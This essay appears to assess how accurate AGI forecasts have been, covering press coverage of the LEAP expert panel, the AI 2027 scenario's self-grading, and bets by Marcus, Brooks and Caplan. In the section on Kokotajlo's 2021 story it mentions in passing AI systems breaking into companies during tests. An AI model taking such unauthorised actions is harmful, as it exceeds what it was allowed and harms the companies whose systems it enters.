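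Comparing individual headlines with the research behind them shows more directly how outlets handle AGI forecasts. Murphy and colleagues emphasised large changes in the abstract of their November 2025 report on LEAP. The median expert expected that by 2030 AI would use 7% of American electricity (roughly seven times the level at the time), assist with 18% of working hours (roughly four times) and provide daily companionship for 15% of adults (roughly two and a half times). The median expert also gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a few famously difficult problems in mathematics.

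The headlines were about superintelligence. *The Register* chose "Superintelligence probably not happening, but AI will still reshape society, expert panel says", according to ETC Journal's *Newsbites 2025 Nov 11* (2025). The headline covers both the experts' doubts and the changes they expected, but doesn't mention that the panel's scenarios for AI progress described the end of 2030. An expert could doubt the rapid scenario and still expect superintelligence in 2035.

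Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* opened with claims by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg, then reported that experts had given the tech leaders' timeline only a 23% chance. The figure was a predicted share of votes for the rapid scenario, not a probability. Gizmodo had repeated the Forecasting Research Institute's original mistake, which *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) helped to expose.

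But Gizmodo also wrongly treated the rapid scenario as the tech leaders' timeline. Amodei's prediction was for 2026 or 2027, while the scenario covered the years up to 2030. The institute had also quoted Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who expected something like AGI in five to ten years. A panelist could agree with him and still think the rapid scenario was unlikely by 2030. Gizmodo left Hassabis out, though it mentioned two other technology executives who doubted the talk of superintelligence.

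Panelists had written 1.7 million words explaining their forecasts. Gizmodo quoted two panelists, who both gave reasons why change would be slow. It reported only near the end that the experts expected AI to be a "technology of the century", like electricity, by 2040. It didn't mention that they gave a 32% chance that AI's impact would be at least as large as that of the printing press or the Industrial Revolution. However, the article ended by noting that experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress before.

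Its most misleading omission was that the experts expected much more from AI than the public did. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the public predicted less progress than experts in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%.

| Forecast | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| US working hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | 10% | 18% |
| US rideshare trips in autonomous vehicles in 2030 | 12% | 20% |
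| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs from AI-discovered drugs in 2040 | 15% | 25% |
| Chance that AI will be at least as important as electricity by 2040 | 43% | 63% |

(The first three rows show medians and the last shows averages.)

A reader with the typical public view would learn from the headline that experts are more sceptical than company heads, but not that they are less sceptical than she is. She could reasonably lower her expectations, even though the study is a reason to raise them. Gizmodo's readers may expect more from AI than the average American does, in which case the headline would mislead fewer of them.

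"The average expert" also hides a lot of disagreement. The most optimistic quarter of experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave about 30% or less.

This coverage made the results seem closer to the status quo than they were, but it doesn't show that the reporters were biased towards expecting little change. A reporter looking for conflict would have written much the same article, because a disagreement between famous executives and a panel of experts makes a good story, and the institute's own summary had a section contrasting the two groups.

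### Headlines about other forecasts

Outlets don't always side with experts. Two months before the panel's results came out, Vox published *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025), with a headline that ended "They were all wrong." The article covered the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress. But "all wrong" is too strong, because the experts were nearly right about one of the AI benchmarks.

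The Vox article itself opened more evenly. It contrasted François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmark and had come to expect faster progress, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had become more pessimistic about how soon AI could learn on the job.

Headlines about surveys of AI researchers also leave out information. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. PYMNTS's headline, *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, includes the year but not the probability. It could equally have said "could arrive by 2027". Readers can't tell from "could" whether 2047 is an early, middle or late estimate.

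A reporter can write an alarming headline and still give readers the probabilities behind it. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* covers a June 2026 study by two MIT research groups. A panel of 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk over three anonymous rounds, seeing each other's reasoning between rounds. They thought 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. When they assumed cost-effective measures to reduce the risks, five were still above 10%.

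IDM helpfully gave the definition of a "catastrophe" in its opening paragraph: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. An expert who expected one extremely expensive cyberattack could therefore predict a catastrophe without expecting anyone to die.

The LEAP experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe far lower, at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The MIT panel gave each of 18 risks a probability more than thirty times LEAP's 2030 figure. Different definitions may explain much of this gap, but a reporter could make expert opinion look alarming or reassuring just by choosing which panel to cover.

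## How accurate were those who predicted faster progress?

People who expected faster AI progress than their contemporaries did have often correctly predicted what AI would learn to do, but expected it too soon. The best of them described the mid-2020s much better than the consensus did. Others confidently gave dates that passed without the predicted event. Some of the most famous dates haven't arrived yet, and many assessments of these forecasts come from the forecasters themselves or their friends.

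### Kurzweil and Legg

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, predicted in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* that computers would match human intelligence by 2029. Over a decade later, the experts whom Müller and Bostrom polled still did not expect the chance of human-level AI to reach 50% until 2040–2050.

The 2029 date can't be graded yet, but Kurzweil also made many predictions for 2009 and 2019. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of those for 2009 and judged 127 (86%) correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong then split the 2009 predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to grade them. Only 42% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". Armstrong later repeated the exercise for 2019 with more volunteers, and more than half of the verdicts were outright "false".

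Much of the gap between 86% and 42% probably comes from predictions that people would commonly use some technology. Kurzweil could count these as correct if the product existed, while a volunteer who had never seen anyone use it would call them false. The gap is too large to come from splitting the predictions differently. Kurzweil's forecasts were also less accurate over longer periods, which is a reason for caution about a date he predicted thirty years in advance.

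Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, wrote on his blog at the end of 2011 that his distribution for the arrival of AGI peaked at 2025 and had a mean of 2028. He used a log-normal curve, which has a long right tail, so his median was about 2027. His forecast has hardly changed since. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection by the writer Jessica Taylor, quotes him saying in 2025 that his forecast now meant a 50% chance of AGI within three years.

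In 2011, Legg gave AGI roughly even odds of arriving by the end of 2026, so if it doesn't arrive by then, that counts only slightly against him. His forecast could still prove more accurate than the consensus of his time. If AGI arrives in 2033, his median will have been six years too early, and the experts' estimate of 2040–2050 will have been seven to seventeen years too late.

### Branwen on scaling

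Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer with no university or laboratory post, published the essay "The Scaling Hypothesis" in 2020, soon after OpenAI described its GPT-3 language model. He argued that neural networks would keep gaining new abilities as companies made them larger and trained them on more data, and that most researchers were wrong to see GPT-3 as an expensive curiosity. At the time, the Metaculus community expected general AI around 2070.

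A good early test came in 2022, when Google's Minerva model did far better on the MATH benchmark than paid forecasters had expected. Minerva was a very large language model with extra training on technical text, so the result fits Branwen's argument. But Google also had the model answer each question many times and took the most common answer, which isn't the same as making it bigger. Since 2024, companies have improved their models a lot by training them to reason through problems step by step. They have scaled up that training too, so the gains could count for or against his argument.

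Branwen gave few dates or probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for the essay or tell from it whether he was well calibrated. The essay does show that an outsider understood the technology better than many people in the field did.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo posted a year-by-year story about AI called "What 2026 Looks Like". Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader who didn't check the date could take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. Alexander later wrote a scenario with Kokotajlo, so he isn't neutral, but he mentions errors about chip export controls, the board game Diplomacy and propaganda.

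| Kokotajlo's story | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2022: companies turn language models into chatbots, which are fun but erratic | OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 |
| 2023: the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train | Roughly right: OpenAI's Sam Altman said GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million |
| 2024: the largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | Close to Epoch AI's estimates for the largest models of the time |
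| 2025: AI plays Diplomacy as well as human experts | Too late: Meta's Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players in an online league in 2022 |
| By 2026: AI propaganda and censorship help split the internet into rival camps | Too dramatic: AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared |
| 2026: AI assistants finally do serious economic work | Right, but too modest |

With 2026 nearly over, Kokotajlo's forecast for the year looks tame. He imagined assistants that did useful office work and AI companions that chatted with people while playing video games with them. He didn't foresee AI systems proving new theorems or breaking into companies during tests. He also expected useful agents to develop from game-playing AI, but companies mostly built them by training language models on coding and computer tasks.

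He therefore expected too little of the technology in 2026 and too much of its effect on politics. Someone who exaggerated everything would only have overestimated.

### Measuring the pace of AI 2027

Kokotajlo's next scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), was far more ambitious. It described a fictional company that automates its own coding in early 2027 and builds superintelligence by the end of that year. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts four months earlier had given 2042 as their date for high-level machine intelligence.

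The team graded its predictions for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). Instead of counting hits and misses, they estimated how fast the world was moving through the story:

pace = time the scenario took to reach a value ÷ time the world took to reach it

A pace of 1 means events are on the scenario's schedule. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025 and reached $500 billion six months later, in October. In the scenario, leading companies reached $500 billion in June, after only two months, so the actual pace on this measure was about a third.

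| Measure | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| 80% time horizon | set to 1 | 0.66 or 1.04 |
| How much AI speeds up software research | set to 1 | about 0.17 |

(The last two rows compare progress with the scenario's own.)

The time horizon has two values because the graph the team published in April 2025 contained an error. Progress was slower than the published curve but slightly faster than the corrected one. The figure for research speed is so low partly because the team now thinks AI was helping researchers less at the start of 2025 than the scenario had assumed.

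The team averaged the measures within each category and then combined the categories, for an overall grade of 58–66%, or "roughly 65%". Weighting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team rejected that method because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. This choice made their scenario look less accurate, which is some evidence of good faith.

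At 65% of the scenario's speed, the 21 months from April 2025 to January 2027 become about 32, and the scenario's year of explosive progress would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team pushed this period back to mid-2028 through mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

They also compared the story with events sentence by sentence. They had expected AI agents to impress people in demonstrations but struggle to find everyday users, while coding agents changed programmers' work. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) supports this prediction and mentions disappointing results from a trial of shopping through ChatGPT at Walmart. But the scenario put its leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and the team thinks the real lead was at most two months.

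A grade of 65% is better than it sounds. *AI 2027* focused on 2027 because its authors considered it the most likely single year, but their median forecasts were later. A typical outcome under those forecasts would therefore have looked slow compared with the scenario.

The scenario was also much more accurate than the crowd on revenue. It underestimated OpenAI's revenue by about 10%, while the median respondent to AI Digest's survey underestimated the combined revenue of three companies by almost half, though working from an outdated starting figure.

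### What changed in the later grades

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised the grade to 70–90%. Some of the increase came from events, especially revenue, but the team had also changed which predictions they graded. They dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss, and some old predictions about computing power. They left out the computing budget of China's leading AI company because they had too little data.

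One fair objection is that authors who grade themselves choose the measures, and may do so after seeing how each one turned out. It makes sense to drop old predictions when estimating the current speed of progress, because a benchmark result from mid-2025 is weak evidence about progress a year later. But dropping them makes the new grade a poor measure of how accurate the whole scenario was. The two grades also can't show that progress sped up between February and August, because they cover different predictions.

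The scenario's worst miss in August was its prediction that public concern about AI would increase. The survey its authors had chosen showed no increase, and they wondered whether they should have picked a different one, because AI seemed much more prominent to them. They may be right, but any forecaster can say this about a failed prediction. The scenario also predicted that China would merge its AI projects into one national effort in mid-2026, and the authors admitted that this hadn't happened.

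The team published a spreadsheet of every prediction and result, so an outsider could calculate a grade that includes all the original predictions. Grading a consensus forecast from April 2025 in the same way, for comparison, would be even more useful.

The largest revision came in November, after METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research from the inside. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI itself had caused about 80% of the speed-up. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of the scenario.

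The measure that was furthest behind in February was ahead by November, but the two grades come from different estimates. The newer estimate depends on a single company and on evidence that outsiders can't check. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public report, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

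Progress still looks slower than predicted on other measures. In a central version of the team's 2025 model, the 80% time horizon reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR's best figure in May was just over three hours. To reach 120 by December, the horizon would have had to double about every six weeks. Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on real work at OpenAI show a much shorter horizon than the scenario's, and that the gap grew between June and October. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, so AI could be ahead of the scenario on Anthropic's tests and well behind it in most people's work.

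### The authors' changing dates

The authors have moved their own dates several times since the scenario came out.

| Published | Change | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Lifland's date for a superhuman coder moves somewhat later | Corrections after feedback |
| December 2025 | Full coding automation moves 3–5 years later | A better model of how AI speeds up research |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's Automated Coder median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 | Impressive new models and faster growth in time horizons |
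| August 2026 | Kokotajlo's median moves to November 2027 | New estimates based on coding speed and revenue |
| November 2026 | Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moves from about 2030 to 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

(A superhuman coder can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. It is slightly more capable than an Automated Coder.)

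The first change comes from AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), and the second from its *AI Futures Model* (2025). A group that was only trying to defend its famous year would be unlikely to move away from it. Forecasters who respond to evidence without a consistent bias would also tend to revise in both directions.

The size of the changes is more worrying. In December 2025 the group changed its forecast by three to five years because it had found that its earlier model was poor, not because of anything that had happened in the world. Lifland had already suspected that the model was poor. In April 2025 it gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, and he privately adjusted this to 2030. In August 2026 he thought the adjustment had been right, but by November his forecast was again close to the original story's.

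People who now credit the group with predicting 2027 should also count the months when its members preferred 2029 or 2031. A fair scoring method would average their forecasts over the whole period, as the organisers of the American intelligence tournament did.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

In late 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the best-known writers on AI risk, argued about whether AI progress would be gradual or come in sudden jumps. They looked for a nearer event they disagreed about and chose an AI reaching gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16% chance, while Christiano gave it 8%, close to the average expert forecast in a tournament the next year.

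AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Yudkowsky had given this a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, for log scores of 1.83 and 2.53 (lower is better). Someone who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, which is a small update. Yudkowsky also thought the event probably wouldn't happen, or at least didn't commit to predicting that it would.

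They had also discussed a harder test, and Christiano gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the Olympiads through 2025. The systems that reached gold level in 2025 solved five of the six problems and failed on the last, which was the hardest under his rule. His probability for the medal was therefore too low, but the event he thought even less likely didn't happen.

The result is only weak evidence about sudden jumps, because the final step was small: a Google DeepMind system had missed gold by one point in 2024. But both men had put low odds on AI winning gold by 2025, so progress was faster than either expected.

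Christiano has since become much more alarmed. Mother Jones reports that in November 2026 he said there was a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. He was by then a member of OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

### Dates that passed

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took four times as long, until IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 1965, Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. They still cannot, after more than three times as long as he allowed.

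Other leading researchers of the 1960s, such as Marvin Minsky, were similarly optimistic, so Simon's forecasts may have been close to the consensus among the people building AI. They were far too optimistic even though he was an insider who understood the machines.

Elon Musk has been wrong about much shorter periods. In 2019 he said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Tesla started a small service in one city in 2025. In 2024 he said AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which Taylor grades as mostly false. In 2025 he said that superintelligence, which he defined as AI smarter than any human at anything, might arrive that year and, if not, would arrive in 2026 "for sure".

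Taylor graded twelve predictions about 2025. Ten were false, nine of them because they overestimated progress. One forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Another expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, but the best score was 37.2%. A third thought an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Taylor made the tenth false prediction himself in 2023, when he said language models would still be unable to solve a certain kind of word puzzle. The only clearly correct prediction came from Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic.

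Some of these forecasters were wrong mainly about timing. In March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. That had not happened by September, but in January 2026 the head of Anthropic's coding product said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer. In late November 2026, thezvi's *AI #196* reported that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. If the proof holds up, the forecaster who gave 60% for 2025 named the wrong company and missed by less than a year. The LEAP experts had given only a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve such a problem by 2040.

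Under strict scoring, a forecast that missed by eleven months is just as false as one that missed by forty years, but the difference matters a lot to someone deciding how soon to prepare.

### Anthropic's date for powerful AI

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work alone for days or weeks. Few companies have made an official forecast this specific, although Anthropic gave no probability.

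Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, tried to make Anthropic's forecast testable in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He took "powerful AI" to mean AI that could run AI research with virtually no human help, do the remote part of scientific research at most companies, and automate the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. He would call the forecast false if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027. In late 2025 he gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true.

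His main reason was that the forecast required progress far above the trend. He expected the 50% time horizon to reach 16 hours and the 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026. He also worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to see what would have to happen first. Engineers would need to be almost three times as productive by June 2026 and five times as productive by September, and AI would need to take over research engineering by December.

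Progress has since been faster than Greenblatt expected. By May, METR had measured both of the time horizons he forecast for the end of the year. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's estimate. Anthropic staff who use its best internal model told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive, more than double what Greenblatt's timeline required.

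That last figure comes from interviews and informal polls, and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers took longer when they could use AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. If everyone at Anthropic were 12 times as productive, one might also expect research to have sped up more than twofold, although a shortage of computing power could explain some of the gap.

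Anthropic's forecast still looks more likely to fail than succeed. It is almost December, and the Indian Express reports that human researchers remain in control of the work, with AI mostly assisting them. AI's abilities are also very uneven. Amodei's description of powerful AI included proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels, but the newsletter that reported the Riemann proof said that AI remains "remarkably bad" at writing.

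Greenblatt's 6% may therefore turn out to be a good forecast of the final event, even though he underestimated the progress that came before it. If Anthropic meant about 50%, as he assumes, a single missed prediction wouldn't show that its forecast was unreasonable.

### How many other forecasts were there?

No one can say how unusual Kokotajlo's success was without knowing how many people wrote similar scenarios in 2021. Readers kept returning to his because it came true. He wrote it for a workshop on stories about the future of AI, and AI Impacts has published some of the others. Grading them all by the same rules would give at least a small comparison group, chosen before anyone knew the results.

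The other remembered forecasts were also selected in some way. Kurzweil wrote a popular book, and people look up Legg's old blog because he went on to found an important company. Simon's predictions survive partly because sceptics have quoted them for decades. A list of famous examples can make people who predicted fast progress look brilliant or ridiculous, depending on who made it.

Taylor notes that her collection is also selective, because people who make striking predictions about the next year usually expect AI to be impressive. Results for the same year were quite different in AI Digest's survey of predictions for 2025, where everyone answered the same questions. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. Those who expected it sooner couldn't choose the most exciting question, and they weren't trying to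 attract readers.

Taylor has also listed more than 70 predictions about 2026 and later years, from both optimists and sceptics. The list is still a convenience sample, but nobody can now leave out the predictions that fail. Several people on it expected AGI or something like it by the end of 2026. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, more modestly predicted that models would work alone for an eight-hour day by the middle of the year. METR's February estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, so he was right by that measure. At an 80% success rate, the estimate for the best model in May was about three hours.

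## How accurate were the sceptics?

Sceptics were right to reject the boldest forecasts for 2025 and the early promises about driverless cars, but several badly underestimated what language models would soon be able to do. Their claims about how slowly AI will change the economy are harder to judge, because most of the deadlines are years away.

### Gary Marcus's bets

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is probably the best-known critic of language models, and he often offers to bet on his views. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk to a bet on the future of AI, but he didn't accept. In *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, Marcus (2024) offered another bet, against Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by around the end of 2025. An investor proposed raising the stake to $10 million. Marcus was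 right, but it wasn't a difficult call, since surveyed AI researchers had recently given high-level machine intelligence only a 10% chance by 2027.

Marcus made a better-defined bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Their article of 30 December 2024, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, lists ten tasks.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film; follow a new novel; write short biographies without invented facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
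| Expert | Write legal briefs without invented cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient humans | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn mathematical proofs into a form that software can check |

Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these by the end of 2027. The loser gives money to a charity the winner chooses, $20,000 if Brundage loses and $2,000 if Marcus does. At those odds, the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is at least 91%. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance, so Brundage's forecast was the unorthodox one.

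Judges chosen by both men will decide whether each task was feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has tried it. They have not ruled yet, but as a rough count for late 2026, a strict judge might accept one or two tasks and a generous judge might accept seven. AI could perhaps already follow a novel at the end of 2025, according to Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*. One could reasonably argue that it can also do the tasks involving films, biographies, legal briefs and proofs, but the terms are strict. The proof test, for example, requires 20 successes out of 20. A Claude model has finished a Pokémon game, but the bet allows only minutes or hours to learn a new game. AI writes most of Anthropic's code, but that doesn't mean the code is bug-free.

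Completing the other seven tasks would not win Brundage the bet, because he also needs AI to produce a great book, a great screenplay or a great discovery with little or no human involvement. One reader of the original post objected that these three tasks go well beyond what most people mean by AGI. Marcus could therefore win even if AI does most office work.

Marcus also predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and Taylor graded this as correct. Again, most people agreed with him. In September 2025, traders on a market listed with Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* gave a 28% chance that any AI would do more than four during the year.

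### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who taught at MIT and founded several robot companies, has kept a much longer record. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions with dates attached about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and he promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that his predictions have held up pretty well but were a little too optimistic.

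Brooks labels his predictions "no earlier than" a year, "by" a year, or "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. In all 18 of his predictions about cars, he says that something won't happen before a certain date, and he gives a date by which it will have happened for only one. A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event comes early. Brooks gets the same credit whether it comes a week after his date or never, so these predictions can show that he wasn't too pessimistic, but not that he knew when things would happen. For example, he said that electric cars wouldn't reach 30% of American car sales before 2027, and people on Twitter called him a pessimist. Electric cars' share in 2025 was below 8.5%.

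He still did far better than the industry. He has collected 20 predictions by major executives about self-driving cars. The deadlines for 18 of them have passed, and by his count, none has come true.

His weakest prediction about cars was that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders choose any pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo, Google's self-driving company, had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted.

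Brooks classes this as "hemming and hawing" rather than a plain failure. He created the category for technology that seems to have arrived but isn't what companies promised. Waymo's cars request help from remote staff in uncertain situations, and Waymo pays gig workers to shut doors that passengers leave open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars sent staff so many requests about unlit traffic lights that some blocked junctions while waiting for responses.

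He has a point, because in 2018 "driverless" meant that no human would need to help. But people in San Francisco can now order a taxi with nobody at the wheel, and a taxi driver who had relied on the 2032 date would have been badly misled. A grader who cared about the service rather than how it works would mark the prediction wrong.

In a related prediction, Brooks said that driverless taxis wouldn't operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, makes this easier to disprove by counting Waymo's service as driverless despite its remote staff. Waymo operated in five cities in 2025 and plans to reach ten in 2026. It would then have to expand from ten cities to 50 in 2027 to prove him wrong.

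He has been most clearly right about robots. He predicted that robots that help elderly people wash or get out of bed, and robots that carry parcels from a van into a house, would not be in use before 2028. In mid-2026 he found no solid demonstration of either. He also reports that companies film their home robots in tidy sets with wide walkways, which fits Marcus's prediction that home robots in 2026 would be "all demo and very little product".

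Brooks answers "No and yes" to the question of whether he saw language models coming. In 2018 he predicted that people would agree on the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning between 2023 and 2027. He counts language models as that thing, though he admits he had no idea what it would be. This is too generous, because language models are deep learning on a larger scale. His prediction about conversational agents was more accurate. He expected a laboratory to demonstrate, no earlier than 2023, an agent that could keep track of a long context, and companies to deploy one in 2025. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but its early versions lost track of long conversations, so his dates were about right.

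### Bryan Caplan's exam

The economist Bryan Caplan made a sceptical forecast that went wrong within months. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan (2023) estimated that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. ChatGPT had just got a D on his labour economics midterm, and he bet Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, $500 that AI would not get As on five of his six most recent exams by January 2029. Caplan would mark the exams himself, and Barnett could appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok.

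OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan (2023) gave it 73 out of 100 on the same exam, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. He had expected a C that year, a B within three years and even odds of an A by 2029. Because the model might have seen his answers online, he then tried an exam from a new course. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan (2023) gave it 74 out of 90, the top score.

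Caplan stood to lose money by giving high marks, so his grades are good evidence. To his credit, he wrote at once that "Base rates have clearly failed me." Barnett (2023), in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, also graded the first exam and narrowly gave it an A. Other examiners could be much harsher. *GPT-4 Fails Economics* reports a score of 4 out of 90 on questions from a University of Rochester course. The deadline for the bet is still two years away. In 2023 Caplan gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck, but after more than three years of further progress, his chance is presumably much lower.

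Barnett had taken the sceptical side in an earlier bet. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, he and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet against people who expected AGI soon. According to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, they would win if AI reached no more than one of a list of milestones by the end of 2025. They conceded and paid well before the deadline, as language models improved quickly on the academic tests in the list. The list also included a robot that washes dishes at close to human speed and a Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. Brooks's reviews suggest that AI has reached neither.

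A bet like this is riskier than it looks. If six unrelated milestones each have a 20% chance of happening, there is about a one in three chance that at least two will. That chance would be different if the milestones depended on the same technology, as several of these did.

### What language models could never do

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks and then Meta's chief AI scientist, made an unusually testable claim in a January 2022 podcast interview. He said that even a vastly more powerful model trained only on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object on it, because no text explains this. Within about a year, language models were correctly answering what would happen to the object.

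In 2023 LeCun gave a mathematical reason to think that language models were doomed. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer irreversibly off track, and these errors are independent, then for an answer of n tokens:

chance of a correct answer = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, a 5,000-token answer would be right only 0.7% of the time. This calculation is correct, but its assumptions don't describe current systems well, because these systems can notice a mistake, go back and fix it, and run code to check their work. By May 2026, the best system could complete software tasks that take people about three hours with an 80% success rate.

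LeCun's broader claim is that language models alone won't lead to human-level AI, which will need systems that learn how the physical world works. Nobody can settle this yet, and even the arrival of AGI might not. Today's leading systems already process images, use software and train on problems with checkable answers. If a descendant of these systems reached human level, LeCun could argue that it was no longer just a language model, and his critics could disagree. To avoid that dispute, both sides would need to agree now on what counts as just a language model.

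Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, is a sceptic only by the standards of AI companies. In 2025 he said that the remaining problems in building AGI were solvable but difficult, and that AGI "feels like a decade" away. That puts it around 2035, fifteen years before the median LEAP expert expects it.

His claims about the systems of the day were easier to check. In the same October 2025 interview, he said coding agents had helped little with a small chatbot he was building, because its code was too unlike their training data. In January 2026 he wrote on X that agents were doing about 80% of his coding. He may well have been right about the agents he tried in October, but the limitation didn't last long. His forecast of a decade could still be correct.

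### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the most developed sceptical argument about deployment in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They accept that AI capabilities may improve quickly, but they expect the economic and social effects to take decades because a better model changes the economy only after several slower steps.

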